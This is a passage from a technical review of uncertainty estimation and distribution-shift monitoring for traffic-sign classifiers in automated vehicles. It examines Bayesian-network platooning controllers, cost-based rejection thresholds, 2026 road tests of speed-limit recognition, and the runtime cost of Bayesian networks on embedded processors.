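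Catching errors doesn't necessarily make a vehicle safer. In a driving simulation, Guerin and colleagues attached a monitor to a pedestrian detector and ran the same scene 53 times, mostly with disturbances such as smoke or sun flare. The monitor caught about three-quarters of the detector's errors but prevented only half of the accidents. It also reduced the share of time the car spent moving by 80 percentage points, because every alarm stopped the car for the rest of the run. They also note that misreading a stop sign is worse than reading a 30 sign as 20, which simple error counts don't reflect.

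### The five pictures again

A probabilistic CNN and a shift detector should give usefully different results on some images. If the network is uncertain about an image that the detector doesn't flag, the sign may just be blurred. When the detector flags an image that the network classifies confidently, the network may be extrapolating beyond its training data. If the detector uses the classifier's features, both can fail on a weight-limit sign that resembles a speed-limit sign.

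None of the shift-detector studies above tested a probabilistic CNN on the same sign pictures, and Bodin and Meding didn't test SafeML or an activation monitor. The results in the table come from different datasets, networks and thresholds, so they can't show which method is better. A fair comparison would set both methods to reject the same share of ordinary signs, such as 5%, and then count how many pictures of each kind they flag, separately and together.

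| Picture | Probabilistic CNN should report | Measured | Shift detector should report | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar sign, blurred | High data uncertainty, little disagreement | Bodin and Meding: entropy rose as accuracy fell, but not enough | No warning if training included such blur | Farhad and colleagues: most distances caught every bad batch, with many false rejections |
| Familiar sign, very dark | High data uncertainty and some disagreement | Bodin and Meding: all methods but dropout were overconfident on nearly black signs | A warning | Arshadizadeh and colleagues: flagged a dark, misread 70 sign; no false-alarm rate |
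| Sign of an unseen class | Strong disagreement | Bodin and Meding: ensembles flagged about 92% of unlisted signs and 8% of familiar ones | A warning | Ferreira and colleagues: MCC of 0.01 to 0.23 on Belgian signs |
| Object that is no sign | Strong disagreement | Hofman and colleagues, on other photographs: ensembles beat a single network | A clear warning | Ferreira and colleagues: MCC of 0.05 to 0.15 |
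| Deliberately altered sign | Strong disagreement, though an attacker may prevent it | Not measured in these studies | A warning, though the change may be too small | Ferreira and colleagues: MCC of −0.01 to 0.19 |

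## How have uncertainty and shift warnings been used to decide what a vehicle does?

An uncertainty estimate affects what a vehicle does only when another program turns it into an action, such as braking or driving on. Gautam and colleagues used the confidence of a probabilistic CNN in this way, and Arshadizadeh and colleagues used warnings from SafeML. Both worked on platooning and adapted a decision model that Kabir, Sorokos and colleagues published in 2019 in *A Runtime Safety Analysis Concept for Open Adaptive Systems*. The original model did not include a camera or a neural network.

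### Six states for a follower

In the scenario of Kabir and colleagues, a leader and a follower drive under cooperative adaptive cruise control (CACC). The vehicles exchange data so that the follower can keep a short gap, which saves fuel but raises the risk of hitting the leader. Without cooperation, they can use adaptive cruise control (ACC), in which each vehicle relies only on its own components. The follower must keep a safe distance and obey the speed limit, and it is always in one of six states.

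| State | Distance | Speed | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| S0 | Safe | Within the limit | Continue |
| S1 | Safe | Above the limit | Slow down to the limit |
| S2 | Too short | Within the limit | Slow down until the gap is safe |
| S3 | Too short | Above the limit | Slow down to correct both |
| S4 | Far too short | Above the limit | Brake to a stop |
| S5 | Distance or limit can't be verified | | Switch to ACC |

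S5 is the fallback. To estimate the state, the follower uses a Bayesian network, a graph of variables linked by conditional probabilities. Each variable $V_i$ has a table of probabilities that depends only on its parents, the variables with arrows pointing to it. The probability of any full combination of values is the product of the table entries:

$$\Pr(V_1, \dots, V_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \Pr(V_i \mid \text{parents of } V_i)$$

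The program enters known values, such as the current speed, and computes the probability of each state. One part of the network compares the speed with the limit, and another compares the gap with the safe distance. A third checks that the two vehicles detect each other and that their distance measurements agree to within a set tolerance, half a metre in the tests.

The network also needs a certificate that the speed limit is valid. Roadside equipment or other vehicles provide this certificate, because a nearby vehicle in a platoon may hide the sign. In one of the six published test cases, the follower drove at 48 miles an hour under a limit of 50, at a safe distance, but had no certificate, and the network selected S5.

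All the inputs in those six cases were certain. In another example with uncertain inputs, including an 80% chance that the speed was within the limit, states S0 to S5 had probabilities of 53%, 13%, 6%, 1%, 0% and 26%. S0 and S1 differ only in speed, so their probabilities are in a ratio of about 80 to 20. The follower acts on the most probable state. Here it would drive on, despite a 26% chance that it couldn't verify its distance or limit and a 14% chance that it was in one of the three speeding states (S1, S3 and S4). Kabir and colleagues call this rule simplistic and suggest choosing the more safety-critical state when two are nearly tied.

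### A camera instead of a certificate

Gautam and colleagues replaced the certificate with a probabilistic CNN. The sign the CNN recognizes sets the speed limit in the Bayesian network, and the probability that this recognition is correct sets the limit's validity.

The CNN uses Monte Carlo dropout at a rate of 20%. The program averages the softmax scores over several passes and takes the Shannon entropy of the average as the model uncertainty. A variance output, trained along with the rest of the network to estimate noise, supplies the data uncertainty. The program adds the two into a total $u$, and a logistic regression converts this into a probability:

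$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a - b\,u)}}$$

The regression learns $a$ and $b$ from readings already marked right or wrong. With invented values of $a = 4$ and $b = 2$, a total of 0.5 gives 95%, 1.6 gives 69% and 2.2 gives 40%.

After 20 passes through the GTSRB training pictures, the CNN had a training accuracy above 95% and a test accuracy of at least 90%. At 90%, it would misclassify 1,263 of the 12,630 test pictures, compared with about 68 for the winning committee of 2011. This isn't a serious flaw in a demonstration, and the errors provide data for the regression. On the test pictures, accuracy was high when total uncertainty was low.

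Gautam and colleagues then tested the controller in four cases where they fixed the validity of the limit at 100% and varied the speed and the distances. The network chose S1, S2, S3 and S4 with certainty. In four more cases, the follower drove at a safe distance at 40 miles an hour under a limit of 50, and they varied only the validity.

| Validity of the limit | State chosen | Probability of that state | Action |
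|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | S0 | 100% | Continue |
| 70% | S0 | 70% | Continue |
| 40% | S5 | 60% | Switch to ACC |
| 0% | S5 | 100% | Switch to ACC |

When everything else is certain, only S0 and S5 are possible. The probability of S0 equals the validity, and S5 has the rest. Choosing the more probable state therefore means driving on if the validity is above 50% and otherwise falling back, which a program could do in one line without a Bayesian network.

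The source of the validity values in the tests is also uncertain. A logistic regression can approach 0% or 100% but never reaches either, so at least two of the four values are rounded or entered by hand. The paper doesn't link any of them to a specific image. The limit of 50 is in miles per hour, whereas German signs use kilometres per hour. Gautam and colleagues state that they generated the evidence for all the other variables artificially. The experiment therefore shows that the Bayesian network responds sensibly to a validity value, but it does not show that the camera supplies sensible values.

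### Adding entropy to variance

The entropy of the averaged prediction is predictive entropy, which already includes data uncertainty. In the earlier three-picture example, the passes over the blurred sign agreed completely, so they gave no evidence of model uncertainty, but this method would measure 0.693 nats of it. Adding the variance output then counts the blur a second time.

The two terms also have different units. Entropy is in nats and has a maximum, while the variance of the noise on the class scores is in squared score units and has no upper limit. The sum treats one nat as equal to one squared score unit, though there is no reason why they should matter equally. The description of the second term is also inconsistent, with one extra output unit for the noise in the text and 43 in the list of layers.

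A regression with two inputs would avoid the problem, because it could learn a separate weight for each:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a - b_1 u_{\text{model}} - b_2 u_{\text{data}})}}$$

The final probability can still be well calibrated on pictures like those the regression was fitted to, even if $u$ is an odd mixture, because the regression learns from actual errors. But a blurred sign and an unfamiliar one can have the same total, and the controller then can't treat them differently.

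A bigger weakness is that Gautam and colleagues report no tests on shifted pictures, such as foreign signs, night pictures or signs outside the 43 classes. A sampled network can be confidently wrong on any of these. The misread picture in the three-picture example had an entropy of only 0.056. With no added noise, the invented regression above would give that reading a 98% chance of being correct, and the follower would drive on.

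### Where should the cut-off be?

Gautam and colleagues call 50% the "acceptable safety threshold" in their network. But whether a threshold is acceptable depends on how much harm each mistake does, and the most-probable-state rule does not take that harm into account.

Suppose acting on a wrong reading costs $A$ and a needless fallback costs $B$, and the reading is correct with probability $p$. Trusting it has an expected cost of $(1-p)A$, and falling back has an expected cost of $pB$. Trust is the cheaper choice when

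$$(1-p)A < pB \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{A}{A+B}$$

| Cost of acting on a wrong sign, relative to a needless fallback | Trust the reading above |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 90.9% |
| 100 | 99.0% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% |

A 50% cut-off is therefore right only if a needless switch to ACC is as bad as driving on a misread limit, which is hard to believe. If driving on a misread limit is 100 times as bad, the follower should use a reading only when its validity is above about 99%. Counting a needless switch as 1, the expected harm in the test with a validity of 70% would then be 30 for driving on and 0.7 for falling back to ACC, yet the network selected driving on.

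The same reasoning goes back to Chow's rule, a 1970 result that assigns a fixed penalty of $c$ to every refusal, needless or not, and 1 to every error. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the two-class version, which names a class only if its probability is above $1 - c$. With $c$ at 0.01, the cut-off is again 99%. The paper also points out that only the side of the cut-off matters, not the exact probability. That helps a little, since a sign classifier needn't be calibrated over the whole range, as long as it can reliably separate readings above 99% from the rest.

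Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, warn that Chow's rule assumes true probabilities and is not appropriate when a program has only estimated them from data. They recommend choosing the threshold from measured rates of correct and incorrect decisions, combined with the costs. Showing with 95% confidence that readings above the threshold are wrong at most 1% of the time requires about 300 independent readings above it without an error.

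The choice between supervisors also depends on how much worse an error is than a needless fallback, which accuracy figures don't show. In the earlier example with 27 errors per 1,000 signs, based on the rates that Weiss and Tonella measured, the strict supervisor caught ten more errors than the lenient one but refused 87 more correct readings. The strict supervisor is therefore better if an error is more than about nine times as bad as a needless fallback, and far better if it is 100 times as bad. At that ratio, using a classifier with 90% accuracy and no supervisor is worse than using no classifier. Over 1,000 signs, its 100 errors would do as much harm as 10,000 needless fallbacks, while permanent fallback would cause 900.

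Another defect of the most-probable-state rule is that its cut-off moves for reasons unrelated to the sign. If the validity is 60% and the speed is certainly legal, S0 has 60% and S5 has 40%, so the follower drives on. If the speed sensor is so poor that the speed has only an even chance of being legal, the 60% splits into 30% each for S0 and S1, and S5 becomes the most probable state at 40%. This result is cautious only because the driving states share their probability. Splitting S5 into two states would have the opposite effect.

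### Passing on more than one number

The harm of a misreading depends on what the sign might really be. Suppose a follower drives at 45 km/h and its CNN assigns a 70% probability to "50". If the other 30% is on "80", the follower's speed is legal either way and it has no reason to fall back. If the other 30% is on "30", there is a 30% chance that the follower is driving 15 km/h too fast. In the design of Gautam and colleagues, the Bayesian network could receive the same inputs in both cases, a limit of 50 and a validity of 70%.

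It could instead receive the probability of every limit and add up those below the current speed:

$$P(\text{speeding}) = \sum_{\text{limits } \ell \,<\, \text{speed}} P(\ell)$$

This would give 0% in one case and 30% in the other. The change would be simple because the CNN already produces the probabilities and Bayesian networks are designed to take such inputs.

McAllister, Gal and colleagues argued in *Concrete Problems for Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2017) that every component of an automated vehicle's software should accept probabilities as well as produce them, and that only the final control command should be a hard decision. The software is typically a chain in which perception finds objects, prediction estimates how they will move, and a decision layer chooses the manoeuvre. If perception passes on only its best guess, the later layers can't allow for the chance that it is wrong.

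They illustrate this with a car approaching a junction, where its perception component fails to detect that an oncoming vehicle is in the turning lane with its indicator on. With hard classifications, the system would have no basis for predicting a turn, but passing on probabilities preserves some chance of one, so the decision layer can slow the car down. They recommend that the decision layer choose the action with the best expected outcome, as in the cost calculation above. This method can also account for the benefit of actions that reduce uncertainty, such as moving to get a better view. If a sign is doubtful, the follower could drop back slightly from the leader and read the next few frames.

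The junction is a hypothetical case, and McAllister and colleagues report no driving test. They also leave practical problems open. Perception can pass on its uncertainty as samples, but running every sample through the later layers may be too slow for real-time use. Passing on probabilities also helps only if the perception component was uncertain. They cite a fatal crash in which a driver assistance system confused the white side of a trailer with bright sky. If a network had given sky a 99% probability, it would have passed on almost no uncertainty for the later layers to act on.

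### A SafeML warning in the same network

Arshadizadeh and colleagues criticise the earlier design because it doesn't address inputs unlike the training data. They use an ordinary CNN with three convolutional layers and use SafeML to compare each picture with the training pictures of the predicted class. The Bayesian network then receives the CNN's answer and a yes-or-no warning. The states have the same numbers as before but somewhat different meanings: S1 covers a largely safe system with one uncertain component, S3 is "elevated risk", and S5 is a critical machine-learning failure, which again triggers a fallback to ACC.

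The paper reports six test cases without SafeML and ten with it. The distances and sensor settings are the same throughout, so only two facts affect the result. Each of the sixteen cases has one of four outcomes.

| | Speed within the limit | Speed above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | S0 most likely (42%); S5 at 4% | S3 most likely (32%); S5 at 4% |
| Warning | S5 most likely (54%) | S5 most likely (42%) |

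A warning therefore always makes fallback the most likely state, even if speed and distance are fine. Arshadizadeh and colleagues intended this, and it improves on a controller that can't react to an unusual image. But as with the probabilistic CNN, the tested part of the Bayesian network is equivalent to a simple rule of falling back whenever the monitor warns.

The percentages are also difficult to interpret. With no warning, a legal speed and a safe gap, S0 gets only 42%, while S3 and S4, the states of elevated and high risk, get 28% together. Nothing in that scenario explains such a high risk. The paper reports no driving data behind the network's probability tables, so the 54% for S5 is better understood as a chosen value than as a 54% chance that the CNN has failed. A controller couldn't safely use these figures to weigh the consequences of its actions until somebody had checked them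 against real outcomes.

### Do the published results fit together?

The paper gives conflicting rules for the warning. The formula flags a picture if the p-value for any one colour channel is 0.01 or lower. A sentence below it requires a significant deviation in all three channels, but the next sentence again requires only one. If the three tests were accurate and independent, the any-channel rule would flag about 3% of familiar pictures and the all-channel rule one in a million. Real colour channels rise and fall together, so the true gap is smaller. The any-channel rule is probably the intended one, since two of the three statements support it.

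The statistical distances for misread signs fill six rows, one per colour channel, so they appear to cover only two pictures, the 70 sign read as 60 and the 80 sign read as 120. The distances lie between 0.0004 and 0.0006. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a distance of 0.0005 would be about an eighth of the smallest step in an ordinary 8-bit image. That is too small for the 70 sign, which the paper describes as strongly dark, so the program must have used a different scale. Another team couldn't reuse the distances without knowing that scale.

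The ten cases with SafeML carry the title of misclassified samples, but four of them are correct readings.

| CNN's reading | Cases | With a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 6 | 6 |
| Correct | 4 | 2 |

Arshadizadeh and colleagues acknowledge the two false alarms, both for 80 signs. The two cases without a warning are a 60 sign read as 60, with the vehicle at 90, and a 70 sign read as 70, with the vehicle at 40. The text describes the 60 sign as misclassified and presents both cases as evidence that errors can spread unchecked when SafeML doesn't intervene. Neither case can show this, because both signs were read correctly. The network also chose the right response both times, S3 for the speeding vehicle and S0 for the other.

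The cases without SafeML have similar problems. Half of them are supposed to be misclassifications, but one of these has a 60 sign and a limit of 60. Another is meant to show the real danger, a speeding vehicle in a state rated fully safe. It combines a true 80 sign, a limit of 30 and a speed of 80, yet lists the limit as higher than the speed, perhaps because two columns were swapped. The danger is real, since any controller that trusts a misread limit will behave this way, but the published numbers don't show it clearly.

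### Errors are not the same as shifts

Arshadizadeh and colleagues picked GTSRB test pictures that their CNN had misclassified and treated them as potential out-of-distribution inputs. But these pictures come from the same camera and drives as the training pictures. Some may be unusual, like the dark 70 sign, while others may be ordinary.

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) explain why the distinction matters in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*. They define a model's scope as the inputs it classifies correctly, and argue that a monitor should reject everything outside that scope rather than everything outside the training distribution. The two targets differ because a model can misread a familiar input or correctly read an unfamiliar one. In one of their examples, brightening small photographs lowered a classifier's accuracy from 94% to 80%. A monitor that rejected every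 brightened photograph would detect the shift perfectly, but the classifier would have read 80% of the rejected photographs correctly.

They also used the known labels to simulate a perfect shift detector on 27 sets of unusual pictures, with two networks per set. Even when the unusual pictures belonged to entirely new classes, the detector typically missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors, because these occurred on familiar pictures. It missed a larger share when the shift came from altered lighting, blur or adversarial changes. None of the pictures were traffic signs, but the same argument applies to them.

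If the GTSRB test pictures all come from the training distribution, a perfect shift detector would flag none of them, including the misread ones. SafeML flagged all six misread signs in the published cases, so it would have to be reacting to something else. It may be detecting darkness or poor contrast, which would be useful because they make errors more likely. Or it may flag a large share of all pictures, whether or not they are read correctly. The false-alarm rate would distinguish between these explanations, but the paper doesn't give one. The published cases include two false alarms among four correct readings, but even if those four had been chosen at random, the true rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 93%.

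Arshadizadeh and colleagues call the false alarms "non-disruptive" because the vehicle only falls back to a safer mode. That may be true of a single alarm, but with frequent alarms the follower would keep leaving and rejoining the platoon and lose much of the fuel saving. If the monitor flagged 3% of familiar pictures and checked eleven frames of each sign, about 28% of signs would cause at least one alarm, assuming independent frames. McAllister and colleagues note that a vehicle designed only to avoid collisions would never move.

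Falling back to ACC was a sensible response to a missing certificate in Kabir and colleagues' design, because the certificate came from outside and ACC uses only the vehicle's own components. In the two later designs, the doubtful reading comes from the follower's own camera, so switching to ACC ends the cooperation with the leader but leaves the speed limit as uncertain as before. Neither paper specifies how fast the follower should then drive. It could keep to the lowest limit that is plausible given the CNN's output, or to the last limit that the CNN read with high confidence. The harm from a needless fallback depends heavily on this choice.

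### How could one test both signals fairly?

Arshadizadeh and colleagues compared their system with and without SafeML, but not with a probabilistic CNN. The dark 70 sign might also have had high entropy, in which case the approach of Gautam and colleagues would have caught it too. SafeML might have caught some of the confident errors that a probabilistic CNN misses. It is impossible to tell from these two papers, because they use different networks and pictures and report hardly any counts.

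There is good reason to expect the signals to complement each other. Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish ambiguity rejection, for inputs that a model can't classify reliably, from novelty rejection, for inputs unlike its training data. A dependent rejector, which uses the classifier's output, suits ambiguity but is only as good as the confidence it relies on. Novelty suits a separate filter, although such a filter can't learn from the classifier's mistakes. The logistic regression of Gautam and colleagues is a dependent rejector. SafeML is close to a separate filter, except that it uses the predicted class to select training pictures for comparison.

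A fair test would use one set of pictures, divided by physical sign so that no sign appears in both fitting and testing. The set should include ordinary pictures, real night pictures, foreign signs, weight limits that resemble speed limits, and objects that aren't signs. Every picture would go through the same classifier and five supervisors: the plain softmax score, the probabilistic CNN, SafeML, a combination of the last two, and one that rejects readings at random. The random supervisor is worth including because the three monitors that Ferreira and colleagues tested were no more accurate than a random baseline.

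Setting every supervisor to refuse the same share of correctly read ordinary pictures matters most for the combination. If each signal alone refuses 5% of these pictures, a rule that refuses when either signal does could refuse up to 10%, and it would catch more errors just because it refuses more often.

The score should then count errors. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to choose thresholds, judges a monitor by whether it rejects wrong predictions and accepts correct ones, whether or not the input is shifted. This standard doesn't require new detectors. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which concerns aircraft landing by camera, notes that many detectors designed for shifts can also detect errors. The most informative result would be a count, for each kind of picture, of the misread signs flagged by only the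 probabilistic CNN, only SafeML, both, or neither.

These counts would also provide what a joint Bayesian network needs. Suppose 3% of readings are wrong, and the probabilistic CNN is doubtful about 80% of the wrong readings and 10% of the correct ones. Suppose also that SafeML warns on half of the doubtful pictures, whether misread or not, and on no others, perhaps because both signals react to darkness. SafeML's warning then adds no information to the CNN's doubt, and the chance of an error when both signals fire is about 20%. But each signal, taken alone, is eight times as frequent on wrong readings as on correct ones (80% against 10% for the CNN, 40% against 5% for SafeML). A network that treated the signals as independent would multiply the two ratios and put the chance of an error at 66%, more than three times the true figure.

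Images alone can't show whether the vehicle becomes safer. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) describes studies that run the same simulated scenarios with and without a monitor, then count the dangerous situations it prevented and its needless interventions. Guerin and colleagues name three quantities to report: safety gain is the harm the monitor prevents, residual hazard is the harm that remains, and availability cost is the lost performance. In a platoon, residual hazard could be the time spent above the true limit or too close to the leader, and availability cost could be the time spent in needless fallback. The simulation should also vary the weight given to a wrong sign relative to a fallback, because the supervisor that is best when that weight is ten may not be best when it is a thousand.

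## What would it take to rely on these methods in road vehicles?

Many cars on sale already read speed limits and show them to the driver, and some also slow down to match. Two road tests in 2026 found that the displayed limit was often wrong. Both tests measured the whole system, not the classifier alone, so they can't show how many of these errors a better uncertainty estimate would prevent.

### Two tests on public roads

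In July 2026, the Belgian road-safety group Johanna.be tested FSD Supervised, a Tesla system that does most of the driving while the driver keeps watch. The group covered about 400 km in three days, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal, *Tesla’s Supervised Self-Driving System Often Misreads Speed Limits, Belgian Safety Group Finds* (2026). The car drove too fast on most of the 30 km/h stretches around Brussels, averaging 44 km/h.

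Speeding doesn't prove that the system misread the signs. *Flanders allows Tesla’s FSD Supervised on public roads* (newmobility.news, 2026) reports that Sweden's transport agency was surprised to learn that Tesla allows the system to exceed posted limits. The car's screen is better evidence, because it showed that the car had recognised the 30 signs at the roadside, yet it often gave the limit as 50. In those cases the classifier was apparently right, and the error arose later, when the system decided which limit applied. A probabilistic CNN would have been correctly confident about the 30 sign.

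Johanna.be campaigns for pedestrians and cyclists. The Reuters report gives no count of signs or stretches of road. Tesla did not respond to Reuters, but earlier that month it had reported, in a published study, that its cars do not speed excessively. The Dutch regulator RDW, which approved the system in April, had done more than 1,000 test runs of its own, according to its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*. It also compared data from Teslas with and without the system. Tesla concedes in *Article 39*, its page of evidence, that drivers may choose when to switch the system on, which can bias such comparisons. The page also describes a study on fixed routes in six European cities that partly avoids this bias. All of this evidence is about the driving system as a whole, so nobody can convert it into an error rate for signs.

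Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, measured how often cars display the wrong speed limit. It tested intelligent speed assistance (ISA), which displays the current limit and either warns a speeding driver or holds the car to the limit. *Real-world testing reveals weaknesses in intelligent speed assist approval framework* (Awan, 2026) describes how Thatcham drove three cars on real roads and checked the display at every change of limit. Delays of up to two seconds did not count as errors. The worst car, an MG ZS, displayed the correct limit over 91.3% of the distance but at only 74.3% of the changes. The best, a BMW i5, was correct over 98.39% of the distance and at 90.3% of the changes.

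To be approved in the EU, a car must show the correct limit over at least 90% of a 250-mile route, according to Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests*. Scoring by distance gives little weight to errors on short stretches. Suppose a 100 km route had 90 km of motorway under a single limit and 10 km of town with nine different limits. A car that got only the motorway right would score 90% by distance but 10% by change of limit. The official route has to mix road types, so such an extreme gap is unlikely, but the MG's results show the same effect. It was wrong at 25.7% of the changes but over only 8.7% of the distance, so its average error lasted about a third as long as the average stretch between changes. Either the errors fell mostly on short stretches or the car corrected itself partway.

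All three cars also displayed limits that don't exist in Britain, including 5, 15 and 100 mph. Thatcham's engineer Yousif Al-Ani wants manufacturers to filter these out. Such a filter would be inexpensive and needs no uncertainty estimate, but it can't catch a 30 displayed as a 50. It also needs an up-to-date list of permitted limits. When a Czech motorway got a limit of 150 km/h, at least two new cars ignored it because their data predated the change.

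### What does the car do when camera and map disagree?

That example comes from Auto.cz's *Jak funguje čtení značek v autě?*, a Czech article on how cars read signs, written with the help of Hana Stolařová, who leads the development of this function at the supplier Valeo. The camera reads the sign, and satellite positioning finds the car's place on a map that stores the limit. If the two differ, the outcome depends on which source the carmaker gave more weight. Most of these maps don't update online, so they are often out of date.

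Manufacturers disclose roughly which sources they use. General Motors relies on navigation data for its sign recognition, most other brands use a camera behind the windscreen, and Maserati and some Nissan models combine the two, according to Jalopnik's *Here's How Cars Recognize Traffic Signs (And Why It Doesn't Always Work)*. Mazda warns drivers that its system may fail in heavy rain, in glare, at tunnel entrances, or when luggage in the boot tilts the camera upwards. Euro NCAP, which awards safety ratings to new cars, describes the MG ZS Hybrid as combining map and camera, so using both evidently doesn't guarantee good results. None of these descriptions specifies the type of classifier or whether it estimates its uncertainty, so the road tests aren't evidence for or against probabilistic CNNs.

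A calibrated uncertainty could be useful here, because it would let the car decide case by case which source to trust. Suppose the camera reads 30 and the map has 50. Let $c$ be the probability that the camera is right and $m$ the probability that the map is. If exactly one of them is right and their errors are independent, then

$$P(30) = \frac{c\,(1-m)}{c\,(1-m) + (1-c)\,m}$$

If the map is right 90% of the time and the picture is sharp, with $c$ at 97%, there is a 78% probability that the limit is 30. If the picture is blurred and $c$ is only 60%, the probability falls to 14%. Always trusting the camera would therefore probably give the right limit in the first case but the wrong one in the second.

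But the formula needs the probability that the camera has found the speed limit that applies to the car, and a classifier estimates only the probability that it has identified the sign correctly. During a test drive in Prague, Valeo's system read "100" from a sticker on a bus waiting at a stop. The sticker did show that number, so a probabilistic CNN could reasonably give the reading 99%. The formula would then give a 92% chance that the limit was 100 in the middle of a city.

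Several common failures are of this kind:

| What goes wrong | What the classifier gets | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| A branch hides the sign | No picture at all | The map |
| The map is older than the sign | A clear sign, read correctly | The age of the map data |
| The sign is on a bus or for another lane | A clear sign, read correctly | The sign's position relative to the road |
| The limit applies only at certain hours | A clear sign, read correctly | The plate below the sign and a clock |
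| The limit ended at a junction | No new sign | A map of junctions |

Researchers at the University of Queensland (2026) drove with Tesla's system for 100 days and found that it had trouble with time-restricted speed limits, such as those in school zones. The junction problem affects Czech and Polish drivers because speed limits end at the next junction in their countries, but not in Germany or Austria. Stolařová's team could get junction locations from the map, but carmakers don't ask for this.

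To display the right speed limit, the system has to find the sign, read it, determine whether it applies, and detect when the limit ends. Suppose it succeeds at these steps 97%, 99%, 96% and 97% of the time, with each rate counting only cases where the earlier steps succeeded. These invented rates multiply to 89.4%, close to the BMW's result. A classifier that read every sign correctly would raise the total to only 90.3%.

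One of Stolařová's examples supports the use of uncertainty or shift detection. Sweden changed the drawing of the running children on its warning sign, and the camera misread the new version as a roadworks sign. Developers had to add the new design to the system's database. A monitor that detected the unfamiliar drawing might have flagged the problem earlier, provided it didn't rely on features that the new sign shares with the roadworks sign.

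### Twenty passes in 40 milliseconds

If one pass through a network takes 2 ms, the 20 passes of a typical Monte Carlo dropout setup take 40 ms. In Meding and colleagues' sequences, a new frame arrives about every 67 ms, so the computer could process one sign per frame but would fall behind with two, which need 80 ms. Reading one sign across eleven frames takes 440 ms of computing, compared with 22 ms using a single pass per frame.

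The 40 ms delay is modest. A car at 100 km/h travels 1.1 metres in that time, and European rules allow two seconds for the display. The greater problem is that the same processor also has to detect pedestrians and lane markings. Spreading the passes over successive frames, for example by running one ensemble member per frame, removes most of the extra work. Applying dropout only to the last layers does too, because the earlier layers then run once and only the last ones are repeated.

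Klein and colleagues replaced repeated sampling with a single, more complicated pass. They start from a Bayesian neural network with a Gaussian for every weight. Instead of drawing weights, the program passes a mean and a variance from layer to layer. For a weight $w$ multiplied by an independent input $x$, the product has the mean $\mu_w \mu_x$ and the variance

$$\sigma_w^2\mu_x^2 + \mu_w^2\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_w^2\sigma_x^2$$

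For instance, the product of a weight of 2 ± 0.5 and an input of 3 ± 1 has a mean of 6 and a variance of 2.25 + 4 + 0.25 = 6.5. The program adds the means and variances of all the products that enter a unit. A ReLU turns negative values into zeros, so its output is no longer Gaussian. The program replaces that output with a Gaussian that has the same mean and variance.

They measured running time on small ARM processors of the kind used in embedded devices. The table gives milliseconds per picture on one of them, the Cortex-A72. The last column, added here for comparison, is 30 times the ordinary network's time.

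| Network | Ordinary, one pass | Bayesian, 30 samples | Bayesian, single pass | 30 ordinary passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small fully connected | 0.094 | 598 | 0.152 | 2.8 |
| LeNet-5, a small CNN | 0.242 | 744 | 1.38 | 7.3 |
| ResNet-18 | 35 | 29,075 | 763 | 1,050 |

The single pass was about 3,900 times as fast as sampling for the smallest network and 38 times as fast for ResNet-18. Most of that gain comes from differences in software. The sampled version ran in Pyro, a general research tool, while the single pass and the ordinary network ran in code that a compiler had tuned for the chip. Thirty passes of an ordinary ResNet-18 in tuned code would take about 1.05 seconds, only 1.4 times as long as the single pass. Drawing the weights would add some time, so the true advantage is probably larger than 1.4 times, but far smaller than 38. An ensemble of five ordinary ResNet-18 networks would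 take about 175 ms, less than a quarter of the time of the single pass.

The loss in quality depended heavily on the pictures. The AUROC columns show how well the uncertainty separated unfamiliar pictures from familiar ones.

| ResNet-18 trained on | Accuracy, sampled | Accuracy, single pass | AUROC, sampled | AUROC, single pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, some ambiguous | 99.4% | 99.3% | 0.994 | 0.940 |
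| CIFAR-10 | 91.5% | 91.2% | 0.892 | 0.959 |
| CINIC-10, harder photographs in ten classes | 81.5% | 63.9% | 0.862 | 0.783 |

The improvement on CIFAR-10 calls for some caution, because Klein and colleagues rescaled the variances to get good detection of unfamiliar pictures but did not do the same for the sampled network. The drop on CINIC-10 is more worrying. They suspect that a Gaussian is too simple for harder tasks. The unfamiliar sign from the earlier example illustrates this concern. Half the sampled networks gave a high probability to 30 and the other half to 80, so their predictions form two separate peaks. A Gaussian has only one peak, so it would fill the gap between them with undecided predictions that none of the networks made.

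In another of their measurements, making only the last layer Bayesian cut the time of the single pass from 1,025 to 36 ms. Performance barely fell on CIFAR-10, with 92.0% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.956, but on CINIC-10 accuracy dropped to 37.7%. Klein also tested an ensemble of last layers on top of one shared network, with a training penalty that keeps the members different. It was the fastest of the methods he compared. However, its members share all their earlier features, so if those features make a weight limit sign look like a speed limit sign, every member starts from the same mistake.

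Storing each number with fewer bits also saves memory. The small sign network with a Gaussian for every weight has about 900,000 numbers, which take up 3.6 megabytes at the usual 32 bits each and 0.45 megabytes at 4 bits. Borras, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Preserving QBNNs*, trained such 4-bit networks on handwritten digits and report up to eight times less memory, with little loss in accuracy or in either kind of uncertainty. Rounding can erase small standard deviations. If the available values are 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on, a standard deviation of 0.003 rounds to zero and the weight's uncertainty is lost. Borras and colleagues therefore space the values logarithmically, which gives finer steps near zero.

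They left the numbers passed between layers at full precision, so the experiment is more about memory than speed. For speed, they cite work by Lin and colleagues, whose 8-bit Bayesian neural networks processed up to 6.9 times as many ImageNet pictures per second as the 32-bit versions and kept their calibration. Those tests ran on Intel server processors, which are very different from the hardware in a car's camera unit.

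The hardware problem looks solvable for a network as small as a sign classifier. But none of these studies shows that the faster versions preserve the uncertainty estimates on traffic signs, particularly dark or unfamiliar ones.

### A Bayesian neural network in last place

Choosing a method is harder than speeding one up. In *Tailored Uncertainty Estimation*, Sicking, Akila and colleagues (2022), researchers at Fraunhofer and Volkswagen, point out that the standard methods differ in estimation quality, ability to generalise and how much computation they need. They propose that developers start from what the application requires. A comparison on images from a real vehicle supports their view.

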